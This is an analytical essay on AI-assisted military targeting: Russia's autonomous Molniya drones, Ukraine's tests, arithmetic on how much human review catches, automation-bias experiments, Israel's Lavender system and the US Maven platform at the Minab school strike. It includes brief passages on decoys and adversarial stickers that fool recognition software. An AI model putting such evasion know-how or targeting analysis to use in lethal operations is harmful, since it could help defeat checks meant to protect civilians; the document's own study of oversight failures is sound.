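The Molniyas had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The one that killed the three people was flying with about five others, and none was transmitting. The memory of its Nvidia module was not encrypted. Ukrainian officials told Kramer they found terrain images for navigation in the memory, and code showing which kinds of object the software would recognise and attack. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules were Jetson Orins.

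The evidence has some weak points. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) notes that the photographed wreckage came from two other drones, not the one that killed the three people. Nvidia could identify the computer but not what Russia had used it for. The code was interpreted by Ukrainian officials, whose country is at war with Russia. Intact examples may also be hard to get. According to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026), the AI version carries a separate circuit that blows it up when someone opens the top cover. Even so, the missing antennas and the code together are much better evidence than anyone has offered for Libya or Chasiv Yar.

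How much the software decided is debatable. One could argue that people selected the gas station and the drone only chose where to hit it. But if the officials are right about the code, the software was looking for any object of a certain type, which in US terms is a class of target rather than a target selected by an operator. Nobody looked through the drone's camera before the attack to see who was there.

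The drone crashed after failing to get around a building beside the gas station, according to The Insider, so the deaths do not show that the software mistook people for a target. A pilot might have avoided the wall, or might have seen 19-year-old Tetiana Bubynets running and turned away. But people had already decided to attack a gas station in a city, and a pilot who followed that order would also have put civilians in danger.

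Defenders cannot jam the command link of a drone that has none, so crews in Zaporizhzhia had to shoot down the AI Molniyas with interceptor drones. Ukrainian officials told the New York Times that Russia has been testing the AI Molniyas over the city since May 2026.

### Ukraine's policy and its tests

Ukrainian officials have mostly promised to keep a person in the decision. In 2025 Ukraine told the United Nations that fully autonomous weapons were among the main risks of military AI, and warned that flawed target recognition could kill more civilians. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the Defence Ministry's AI centre, told AP in April 2026 that the goal was "not about reaching 100% autonomy". He has also denied that fully autonomous weapons are being developed and stressed that a person makes the final decision, according to Euromaidan Press. Military officials still said in October that people make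 the decisions on lethal force, while developers warned that autonomous weapons were getting closer, according to Radio Slobodna Evropa's *Ukrajina testira dronove s umjetnom inteligencijom* (2026).

Other senior figures have been less cautious. In April, Kyrylo Budanov, the head of the president's office, called for drones that can identify targets independently, according to Cyber Daily's *Ukrainian official advocates for artificial intelligence, autonomous drones for battlefield deployment* (2026). On 30 July, Mykhailo Fedorov, whom President Volodymyr Zelensky had just dismissed as defence minister, said Ukraine had already tested a drone that chooses its targets with no radio link to a pilot. He told Kramer (2026), in *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*, that the tests were strikes in Russian-occupied Crimea and that the drone was not in mass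 production.

Fedorov was in a position to know, and his admission is more believable because it fits poorly with the official position. But he is also a leading advocate of robotic warfare, and he named the maker of an AI weapon being tested in Ukraine as the kind of company he might join. The interview gives no number of strikes and does not identify what the drones hit. Meduza notes that nobody has reported deaths from the tests.

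Tsvok and Fedorov could both be telling the truth if they mean different things. An official may use "fully autonomous" to mean a system that handles a whole mission without human involvement. A drone that people launch towards a chosen area would not qualify, even if its software then picks the target. The drone in Crimea would, however, be an autonomous weapon under the US definition. Ukraine had no legal definition of its own when CSIS examined the question in March 2025.

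## What a human check adds to a machine's judgment

Ukraine tested drones in Crimea that chose their own targets without a radio link, so nobody could catch a mistake. How much that matters depends on how many mistakes a person would have caught.

Suppose a drone's software examines 1,000 vehicles around a town, 20 of which are military. It recognises 95 percent of the military vehicles, or 19, and wrongly flags 3 percent of the 980 civilian ones, or about 29. The software classifies about 97 percent of all the vehicles correctly, yet only 39 percent of the roughly 48 vehicles it flags and would attack are military. Statisticians call this a base-rate problem, and it arises here because there are 49 civilian vehicles for every military one.

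Suppose a person reviews each flagged vehicle and approves 95 percent of the military ones and 10 percent of the civilian ones. The reviewer would approve about 18 military and three civilian vehicles, so 86 percent of the strikes would hit military vehicles. If the reviewer mostly defers to the software and approves 70 percent of the civilian vehicles, that share falls to 47 percent.

In general, the odds that an approved target is military are

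original odds × (software's hit rate / its false-alarm rate) × (reviewer's hit rate / reviewer's false-alarm rate)

The original odds here are 20 to 980. The software's judgment multiplies them by about 32, the careful reviewer's by 9.5 and the deferential reviewer's by 1.4. The table shows how other reviewers would do.

| Reviewer | Military vehicles passed | Civilian vehicles passed | Share military |
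|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0 | 29.4 | 39% |
| Careful | 18.1 | 2.9 | 86% |
| Mostly defers | 18.1 | 20.6 | 47% |
| Refuses half at random | 9.5 | 14.7 | 39% |
| Careful, but half the false alarms also look military to a person | 18.1 | 16.2 | 53% |

A reviewer can refuse many strikes without checking them well. Refusing half at random would halve the number of strikes, but each remaining strike would be as likely as before to hit a civilian vehicle.

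The last row is probably the most important in practice. The reviewer's error rates have to come from vehicles the software has flagged, and the civilian vehicles among them are the ones that look most like military vehicles. If a farm truck with a long pipe on its back fools the software, it may also fool a person looking at the same picture. A reviewer who wrongly approves 10 percent of ordinary traffic as targets could therefore do much worse on the flagged vehicles. The check is useful to the extent that the person's errors are independent of the machine's, so a second camera angle or a radio intercept may add more than a person reviewing the same image.

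The check matters less where fewer of the vehicles are civilian. If 500 of the 1,000 vehicles were military, 97 percent of the flagged ones would be military even before review. The careful reviewer would stop about 14 wrongful strikes and about 24 proper ones.

Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that the main risks of military AI come more from how people use and over-rely on it than from the technology. The example only partly supports this, because even the deferential reviewer does slightly better than the software alone, 47 percent against 39. But a commander who expects 86 percent may deploy software that nobody would have trusted by itself.

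### How well software recognises targets

Published figures for Maven are few and hard to compare. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that people working with the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for Maven, or 30 percent in snow. These hit rates don't count false alarms, so software that labelled every vehicle a tank would score 100 percent.

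If the software finds 60 percent of the tanks and a person then confirms 84 percent of those, together they find only about half of all the tanks. A reviewer who sees only what the software flagged can't recover the targets it missed.

Accounts of Maven's first combat trials seem to conflict. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, citing Defense One, says the system was about 80 percent accurate after a week at identifying people, vehicles and types of building. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Katrina Manson's book on the project, describes a system in Somalia that special operators at first found useless and disconnected. It later became helpful at times, though more than half of its detections were still wrong. Both accounts could be true, since the software in the worked example classifies 97 percent of vehicles correctly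 but is wrong about 61 percent of those it flags. The accounts may also describe different weeks or versions of the system.

Performance also depends on whether the training pictures resemble the battlefield. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says that Maven was not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks when Russia invaded in February 2022. Americans gathered more satellite images and retrained the algorithms overnight, using images of the long columns of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv. *Point, click, destroy*, a reposted article about Manson's book, adds that the algorithms struggled with tanks whose turrets had been blown off, and that training one algorithm might take 10,000 labelled images. A person who has never seen a tank without its turret can probably still work out what it is. A human check should help most with this kind of error, because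 the person and the software fail for different reasons.

Recognition is harder on board the drone. According to Bateman and Manson, developers fed Maven's algorithms pictures of Chinese warships so that they could run on American drones. The algorithms sometimes recognised a destroyer, but the effort partly failed because the software was difficult to fit to many types of drone. Some people in the US military would accept more errors at sea because they think merchant ships would have had time to leave. They are counting on better original odds in the formula to make up for weak recognition, which could be reasonable if the merchant ships have in fact left.

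An enemy can also cause errors on purpose. If it parks 50 inflatable tanks around the town and the software flags 40 of them, the military share of the flagged vehicles drops from 39 percent to about a fifth. A reviewer looking at the same pictures might also mistake most of the inflatables for real tanks, because they are made to fool people as well as machines. A thermal camera might show that they have no warm engines, unless the enemy has put heaters inside.

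Some tricks fool software but would usually not fool a person. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues point out in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* that small stickers can make a self-driving car misread a stop sign. Tiny changes to the colours of an image can have a similar effect. Human review is therefore a better defence against doctored images than against good decoys. Camouflage mostly makes the software miss real targets, which then never reach the reviewer.

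All these accuracy figures are old, and image recognition has improved since. Manson said in March 2026 that outsiders can't judge whether the Pentagon is moving too fast without concrete examples of where its algorithms are and aren't reliable. In October, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) described a report by congressional auditors that Pentagon AI projects do not always closely follow the department's own guidelines. The projects they surveyed included some for target recognition and for seeing through camouflage.

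### Whether people catch the errors

Experiments on how much people defer to a machine's judgment have produced very different results. People seem to defer less when they have more to look at, although the studies also tested different groups of people.

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) gave participants very little visual information. Each of the 12 trials showed eight grey aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, four with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to recall which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with the answer at random. The participant could then change the answer before choosing whether to fire a missile.

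In a university sample of 135 people, participants reversed their answer 58.3 percent of the time when the robot disagreed. Their first answers were right 72.1 percent of the time, but accuracy fell to 53.8 percent when the robot disagreed. In an online sample of 423, participants reversed their answer in 67.3 percent of disagreements, and accuracy fell from 65.0 percent on first answers to 41.3 percent when the robot disagreed, below the 50 percent expected from guessing.

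The robot's manner made little difference. When one version gave its verdicts only in a text box, as targeting software might, people still reversed their answers 65.1 percent of the time. When the robot agreed, people who kept their answer became about 16 percentage points more confident, although its opinion was random and gave them no information. An officer who agrees with targeting software might likewise feel surer than the evidence justifies.

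The participants may not have been careless. The robot had warned them that it could make mistakes, but nobody had told them that its advice was random, and they never learned which answers were right, so they had no good way to find out that it wasn't competent. Online participants rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, and someone who is half sure of a fading memory has good reason to switch to an answer from a source they think is more reliable. Holbrook and colleagues also state that the task does not model how the military identifies targets.

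Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a task in which people could usually see some of the evidence. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from its wings and tail, which were partly hidden. They then received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. Sometimes they received no advice, and their first answer stood.

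People switched 23 percent of the time overall. When the advice came from AI, the predicted rate was 20 percent for those who knew least about AI, 25 percent for those with a moderate background, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn take this as a sign that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. But the switching rate measures reliance, and some of that reliance was sensible because the advice was often right.

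In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, took the same test. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared them with 702 members of the public from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the public. The paper's summary tables give 14 percent for cadets and 23 percent for the public, while its text gives 6.5 and 11.6 percent.

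The cadets also paid more attention to how good the advice was likely to be. They switched in 8.5 percent of cases when the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" and in 4.6 percent when it was still in testing. The young civilians switched at nearly the same rate for both, 11.7 and 11.4 percent. In the easier rounds, where the picture was enough to find the right answer, the civilians followed wrong AI advice in 9 percent of trials. That figure isn't directly comparable with Holbrook and colleagues' rates, because it is a share of a total that includes trials in which the advice was right.

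Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' education helped, but they can't show it. A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at recognising aircraft. They got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, compared with 52 percent for the civilians, who were close to guessing and so had more reason to take advice. The two surveys were also three years apart. One of the three authors works at West Point, which might make the favourable explanation more attractive, though the paper presents its findings as limited.

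In a 2024 study in Australia, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues had 81 trainee officers act as gunners protecting a patrol. Each watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds and decided whether to shoot the person who appeared. Some clips had labels like those of recognition software, and some of these were wrong, but the labels had no significant effect. Trainees who saw clear video chose correctly 77.6 percent of the time, compared with 69.4 percent for a second group who saw darkened and blurred video.

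Wrong labels did not mislead the trainees, but correct labels did not help them either, and some of them needed help. By the study's estimates for clear video, a trainee who faced a person in military clothing with a rifle and a wrong label made the right choice 94 percent of the time. When the person held an oddly shaped camera instead, the figure was 32 percent, so most trainees would have shot somebody holding a camera. Trainees mostly felt sure of their decisions even when they were wrong. Many said they stopped trusting the labels after noticing the first mistake. The blurred round had only 27 participants, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

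The study closest to real targeting is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), which Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July. They built a close replica of a military targeting system and tested it in two experiments on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system, especially if many civilians might die. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky says the team found no evidence of automation bias but cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

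This is strong evidence against the idea that soldiers will always approve whatever a machine proposes. It is weaker evidence that they catch its errors, since a reviewer can be suspicious of a machine without being good at telling its true alarms from its false ones, for example by refusing half the targets at random.

### What students and online volunteers can show

Experiments on students and online volunteers can show that a tendency exists and what makes it stronger or weaker, but they are a poor guide to how often a trained crew would make the same mistake. The participants had only minutes of practice, made their choices alone and risked nothing. A real crew has colleagues and perhaps a lawyer to consult, but it may also have been awake for 18 hours.

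Horowitz and Kahn defended studying members of the public by arguing that relatively junior personnel would do this kind of identification, and that there was no reason to expect them to differ from anyone else. Their later study with Samotin weakens that defence, because the cadets did differ. But training does not necessarily make people more sceptical. The Army had taught the Patriot crews of 2003 to trust their system, and an untrained volunteer might have hesitated longer.

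The machine in the experiments was also wrong unusually often. People tend to stop checking software that is nearly always right. Kahn and colleagues cite a review finding that people wrongly deferred to constantly accurate automation significantly more often than to automation whose accuracy varied. An experiment in which half the advice is wrong may therefore give people more reason to stay alert than a good targeting system would.

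Cadets also lack the experience of commanders. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed much more senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about what shapes their trust in AI for strategic decisions. Stated trust is useful to know, but an officer who says that AI needs close supervision might still accept a bad recommendation at the end of a long shift.

### How to get a better check

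Having people write down an answer before they see the machine's does not protect that answer if they can quietly change it afterwards. Participants in Holbrook and colleagues' experiments decided first, and most still changed their answers when the robot disagreed.

The check does leave a record of the disagreement, which the force can use. The force could forbid the reviewer from changing their answer and send every disputed target to a second person who doesn't know which verdict came from the software. The reviewer would also need to see some vehicles that the software had not flagged, since otherwise a vehicle's presence on the list would reveal the software's verdict. Mixing 48 unflagged vehicles in with the 48 flagged ones would double the review time from four hours to eight, at five minutes per vehicle.

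Showing evidence instead of only a score seems to help, within limits. In the Israeli experiments, more detailed information removed the gap between trust in people and trust in the system, and according to the abstract, explanations also led to more thoughtful evaluations. But an explanation that makes people approve more strikes is an improvement only if the additional strikes are good ones. Kahn and colleagues, drawing on other research, warn that overly simple or demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI. They report better results from designs that make people verify the output independently.

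Independent verification gets harder when software also decides what counts as evidence. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) gives the example of a commander who tells an AI agent built on a language model that a hostage may be in one of several trucks. The agent searches the sensor data and picks a truck because three cameras caught a patch of blue that matches the hostage's clothes. Such an agent could also send out another sensor when the data are inconclusive, or choose which of two conflicting reports to rely on. Davidovic argues that human judgment becomes ineffectual in the parts of the process where these agents work, and that some of these agents therefore cannot justifiably be used in lethal operations.

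Davidovic's argument is a strong reason to keep the original feeds available to the reviewer, but a weaker one for giving up on such agents altogether. One might reply to it that human analysts have always chosen what to show their commanders, and that nobody thinks this makes a commander's judgment worthless. This reply has some force, but it is strongest when the commander can get a second opinion from someone who has seen the raw material. A reviewer who sees only the three pictures with blue in them will probably agree with the agent, while one who can open the other feeds might notice that the driver of the next truck is also wearing blue. Access to those feeds makes the reviewer's errors more independent of the agent's, which by the earlier arithmetic makes the check more valuable.

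Training is a popular recommendation. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends it together with better design and procedures. The nine-country results suggest that a short introduction to AI might be worse than none if it takes people from knowing nothing to knowing a little. This is speculative, because Horowitz and Kahn compared people with different backgrounds and did not train anybody. Practice at the task itself looks safer. People who got every practice round right switched to the AI's answer 18 percent of the time, compared with over 25 percent for those who got none right.

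Reviewers could keep practicing on the job if the military inserted false targets among the real ones, provided that the system made it impossible to fire at them. Airport scanners sometimes do something similar, adding a picture of a fake weapon to the image of a bag to see whether the screener notices. The false targets would keep reviewers alert even when the software was nearly always right. They would also show how many false targets each reviewer passes, a number in the formula that nobody seems to know for real crews.

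More time helps if the reviewer has useful information to examine. The Australian trainees had 20 seconds and a clear view, and the researchers think this may be why they relied so little on the labels. In Horowitz and Kahn's test, people switched more often in the harder rounds. Kraus quotes an officer from Manson's book who described rapidly agreeing with Maven's conclusions: "Accept. Accept. Accept." A reviewer working at that pace probably could not compare two camera angles. Holbrook and colleagues let people deliberate for as long as they liked, but the time helped them little because the picture they were shown did not contain the answer.

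### When the person is the weaker judge

People make terrible mistakes without software. A US drone strike during the withdrawal from Kabul in 2021 killed ten civilians, and Maven was not involved. According to Kraus, one member of the Maven team claimed that the ten would have lived if resistance at Google, an early contractor, had not delayed the project. Another, who had witnessed a friendly-fire incident in 2011, told Manson that "an algorithm would never have taken that shot".

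Neither claim is testable, and both men had worked on the product they were defending. The more modest claim that software notices things people miss has better evidence. During an early raid, one of Maven's algorithms detected a person hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. Manson says teams of five would stare at drone video all day and still miss a lot. Software doesn't get bored or frightened. The crew of the Vincennes misread correct data about an airliner's climb during a gunfight, and we can learn little about people in that state from an unhurried reviewer in a laboratory.

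If software became reliable enough, human review could add more errors than it removed. If 990 of 1,000 flagged vehicles were military, the careful reviewer from the worked example would stop nine of the ten wrongful strikes but refuse about 50 proper ones. Total errors would rise from ten to about 50.

These errors are not equally bad, though, because a strike on a bus can't be undone, while a refused target is often still there for a second look. The careful reviewer is still worth keeping if preventing one wrongful strike justifies losing about six real targets. The deferential reviewer stops only three of the ten wrongful strikes and refuses as many real targets as the careful one, so is worth keeping only if preventing one wrongful strike justifies losing about 17. The balance is different for a ship under missile attack, because a wrongful refusal can kill the crew.

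The main lesson from human error may be that people need checking too. The formula gives the same result whether the person or the software goes first. Software reviewing a tired officer's proposed targets could therefore prevent as many mistakes as an officer reviewing the software's, as long as their errors are independent. A force could require both to agree before any strike. If each approves 95 percent of real targets, the force would still attack about 90 percent of them.

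## Approval at wartime volume in Gaza and Iran

In Israel's war in Gaza and the US war on Iran, software proposed targets very quickly and people formally approved the strikes. The software supported decisions about all kinds of strikes, including those by crewed aircraft and missiles as well as drones. The best-documented mistake, at a school in the Iranian city of Minab, involved cruise missiles. Both campaigns are still relevant to drone targeting because people approve targets on a screen in much the same way whatever the weapon.

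Approval is nominal if a person with authority says yes, and effective if that person would have rejected a wrong target. Telling which kind a force has requires knowing what the approver saw, how long they had to decide, whether they could refuse, and whether a slower check would have caught the mistake.

### Lavender and the Gospel

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, described a system that marked people in Gaza as suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how closely they resembled known militants. Changing phones often or sharing a WhatsApp group with a militant could raise the score. At its peak the system marked as many as 37,000 people, though the number depended on the threshold the army set.

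About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names and judged 90 percent of them correct. The army then gave sweeping approval to use the lists. If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the lists had been marked wrongly. Nobody has published how many of those people Israel attacked.

In the first weeks, according to Abraham's sources, the army also allowed a strike on one junior militant to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians. It sometimes accepted more than 100 civilian deaths in a strike on a senior commander.

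The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, lists buildings instead of people. A former intelligence officer called it "a mass assassination factory" in an earlier +972 report, which The Conversation summarises. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in 2023 that such software had produced 100 new targets a day in the 2021 fighting, whereas analysts had previously found about 50 a year. There seems to be no public error rate or review time for the Gospel comparable to Lavender's, so the evidence on approval in Gaza is mostly about Lavender.

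Abraham's account rests on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who, according to Common Dreams, had "first-hand involvement" with using AI to generate targets. The Guardian ran the same testimony, but +972 had shared it with the paper (Fortune, 2024), so the Guardian's report is not independent confirmation.

### What 20 seconds could catch

Longreads (2024) reproduces a passage in which one officer spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just long enough to make sure the person was male. The army did not require officers to look at the raw intelligence or find out why the machine had chosen someone, so they could approve a bombing after seeing little more than the machine's conclusion.

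Checking the target's sex makes some sense, since the armed groups' fighters are men and a woman on the list is almost certainly a mistake. But it catches only that mistake. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 names on a list are wrong, and 20 of those are women (an invented share). Removing the women leaves 80 wrong names among 980, so the error rate falls from 10 percent to about 8. If a militant had given his phone to a brother or a son, which one source said happened often, the new owner would pass the check.

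A longer look could have caught some of these errors if the officer had opened the file. In a February 2025 investigation, the Associated Press reported an Israeli intelligence officer's account of several people whose profiles had a spreadsheet attached, titled "finals" in Arabic. It turned out to list at least 1,000 school students taking exams. The intelligence officer said the spreadsheet was the only incriminating evidence in the files, and that the people could have been wrongly flagged if he had not checked it. Confirming that the targets were male would not have revealed the mistake.

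Other errors depended on when the officer checked. A third system, Where's Daddy?, alerted the army when a marked man returned home, often to his family. Some of Abraham's sources described bombing a house after the man had left. A quick look at the house just before the strike might have prevented that, but more time with his file the day before would not have.

Officers could apparently refuse a name, and the published testimony describes no punishment for doing so, but they had little reason to refuse. Operators often treated the system's recommendations as though they were human decisions, according to reporting cited by Just Security, and one officer told the Guardian about constant pressure from superiors to bring more targets.

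Better checking would not have changed the rule on civilian deaths. If all 1,000 names on a list were correct, an allowance of 15 to 20 civilians per target would still permit 15,000 to 20,000 civilian deaths. That is the maximum allowed, not an estimate of how many people such strikes killed. Commanders set the allowance, and an officer who carefully checked every name and approved strikes within it would have been following the rule.

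### The Israeli reply and later reporting

The Israeli military told the Guardian that it does not use an AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict who is one. It described the system in question as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and officers to weigh the expected military advantage against the expected harm to civilians. It rejected the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

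The military's and the officers' accounts of how targets were checked could both be true, because the military was describing its rules and the officers were describing what they did. Their accounts of what the software does are harder to reconcile. In a 2023 lecture, which Abraham's article also discusses, a data-science chief from Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a machine-learning tool that finds new suspects by their resemblance to known ones. In a 2021 book written under a pen name, the unit's commander called people a "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets. Neither the lecture nor the book proves how officers used Lavender in October 2023, but they make the military's flat denial less convincing.

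Later reporting gives the most support to the figures on civilian harm. In December 2024 the New York Times, drawing on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, described an order from 7 October 2023 that let mid-ranking officers endanger up to 20 civilians per strike. It also found a few strikes on Hamas leaders that commanders expected to endanger more than 100 civilians. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed after the Hamas attack but said it had followed the law.

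Human Rights Watch examined four of Israel's digital tools in September 2024, including Lavender and the Gospel, and concluded that they relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. It had no access to the systems. The 20-second and 10 percent figures still come mainly from the original six officers, and no outside body seems to have audited the lists.

### A thousand targets on the first day

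By 5 March US forces had hit more than 2,000 targets in Iran, about half of them on the first day, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). Admiral Cooper called the effort nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003.

Senior officials said that Maven helped identify the top-priority targets and choose weapons for them, according to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026). *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, says such platforms can also estimate the harm to civilians. A commander who weighs an attack against its likely civilian deaths before approving it might therefore be getting both the target and the estimate from the same software. RUSI adds that it is unclear how closely people oversaw these functions in Iran.

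The number of strikes in a day does not show how long anyone spent reviewing them. Many of the targets were buildings. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) describes a list of Iranian targets that the United States compiled over decades and that military lawyers scrutinise. Reviewers normally check each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike.

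The number of targets people refused is also hard to determine, because the military has published no count of rejected proposals. NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours* says Maven produced more than 1,000 strike options on the first day, which is about the number of targets US forces hit. This could mean that people approved nearly everything, or that a journalist derived the number of options from the number of strikes.

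In the video of 11 March, Cooper promised that humans would always make the final decisions. Nobody has produced evidence that this promise was broken, but it does not cover how much the person deciding would know. The same day, the New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible for the strike on the school in Minab.

### The school in Minab

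On the morning of 28 February, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school, next to a base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian casualties, identified at least 157 dead, most of them children, and at least 95 wounded. A UN fact-finding mission also reported 157 dead, including 123 children, and concluded that two American cruise missiles had hit the school, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died.

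The deaths and the destruction of the school are well established, and the evidence that the United States fired the missiles is strong. But as of June, the US government had said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the neighbouring base. Almost everything known about why the attack happened comes from unnamed officials who spoke to reporters, and some of those officials may have wanted to shift the blame.

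Their accounts mostly agree on how the error arose. The school building had once been part of the base. People briefed on the investigation told the New York Times that officers at US Central Command had worked out the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. The Washington Post (2026), which spoke to more than a dozen people, also heard that the probable cause was an intelligence error on the target list. The building had been a school since at least 2016, according to reports collected by the aggregator Particle News.

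There seem to have been several chances to notice:

- An analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, but the note never reached the people choosing targets, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder.
- Satellite pictures showed new walls and a separate entrance, Albergotti writes, and a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school.
- The Pentagon's own target-development software carried alerts to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).
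- Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site before the strike. Bloomberg's investigation, as EconoTimes summarises it, linked their absence partly to staff cuts.

The alerts may be the most important of these. Cohen reports in CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders bypassed them for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. Two of Cohen's sources said this directly contributed to the strike. If they are right, someone with the authority to stop went ahead despite a stated reason not to.

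### Would a slower check have saved the school?

It is only partly known what the person who approved the Minab strike saw. The record listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and Bloomberg's sources said that Maven then recommended it as a target for the first day. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Fecteau of the US Army writes in Global Security Review's *Why the "First AI War" is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) that people validated the strike with satellite imagery and intelligence reviews. Fecteau gives no source, and a validation that missed the school can't have been very thorough. It is also unclear whether the final approver saw the alerts or another commander had already dismissed them.

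No one has reported how long the approver had to decide. The site was on a list long before the war, so the staff as a whole had years to review it. In the final days, work on the list of proposed targets took minutes, compared with hours in earlier conflicts, according to Bloomberg's sources.

Another half hour with the same file might not have helped the reviewer. Albergotti notes that without comparing new satellite photos with old ones, reviewers would have had little reason to doubt that they were looking at a military site. They needed a second source, and one was easy to find. A ten-minute search probably would have revealed this mistake, though not every search would have found one. Searching for ten minutes on each of 1,000 sites would take 21 people about a day.

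Waiting would also have done little harm, since a building stays where it is. Commanders might answer that surprise doesn't last, so in the opening hours of a war they want to hit as much as possible before the enemy reacts. That is a much better reason to start with the sites whose records are current, and leave the ones with alerts for the second day, than to ignore the alerts.

The check that officers described in Gaza was too cursory to catch most errors, and the rules allowed such a check. The American process had more steps and, on paper, much better ones, but at Minab its safeguards apparently failed because people skipped them or never received what they needed.

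### What the software did

Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) says that a Pentagon investigation found AI-assisted targeting and outdated intelligence had both contributed to the strike. Palantir, which builds the Maven platform, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The company has an interest in saying so, but whether it is right depends largely on what counts as a fault. A program that correctly ranks a site using the data it was given has worked as designed, even if the data are ten years old.

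Bloomberg's sources had a different criticism, that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. The experiments on automation bias try to measure this kind of deference, which could have happened even if the program had no defects. It is also consistent with CNN's account, because commanders may have trusted the software's list but dismissed its warnings, perhaps because the list helped them strike more targets and the warnings slowed them down.

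The claim that "Maven recommended the site" is vague. According to CSIS, Maven is a Pentagon programme with many parts, including image-recognition software, and the Maven Smart System is the platform that draws on them. The recommendation could have come from a model that recognises buildings, a formula that ranks database entries, or something else. Albergotti reports that the military mostly uses AI for unknown or moving targets. If so, the software's main contribution at Minab may have been to move an old entry quickly to the front of the queue.

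Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic, was also part of the platform. Early reports gave it a large role, with The Decoder describing it as embedded in Maven and suggesting roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti describes it as scanning and summarising documents. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concludes that a chatbot like Claude apparently did not play a decisive role in choosing the target. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the Minab strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*.

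Claude was in the system, but no public evidence shows that it selected the school or summarised the file on it. The Pentagon also used another language model, Elon Musk's Grok, in Project Maven for operations against Iran, according to a US government legal brief cited in Outlook India's *US Military Deployed Elon Musk’s Grok AI For Iran Airstrikes*.

### The approval button and the database

On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." According to Oliverio, she told the commission that the person making the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the system's recommendation.

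Gaza is good evidence for the first two, if the officers' accounts are accurate. Minab fits them less well, because the information existed, commanders could apparently have acted on the alerts, and they had created much of the time pressure themselves. Of the things on Mysyshyn's list, they may have lacked only the inclination to stop.

Approval is also getting physically easier. According to *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* (Rozouvan, 2026), parts of Palantir's software can be automated to the point where an operator approves a target and the system connects the sensor to the weapon. In trials, a soldier approved targets on a phone or tablet. The record of an approval may look the same whether the soldier studied the target carefully for an hour or glanced at it for two seconds.

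Many people who know the American system best reject the emphasis on AI. They say Minab was a database error, a human failure that software did not cause and could not fix. RUSI calls it a human error, Fecteau blames flawed intelligence and the fog of war, and Albergotti's sources blame the people who build the target lists.

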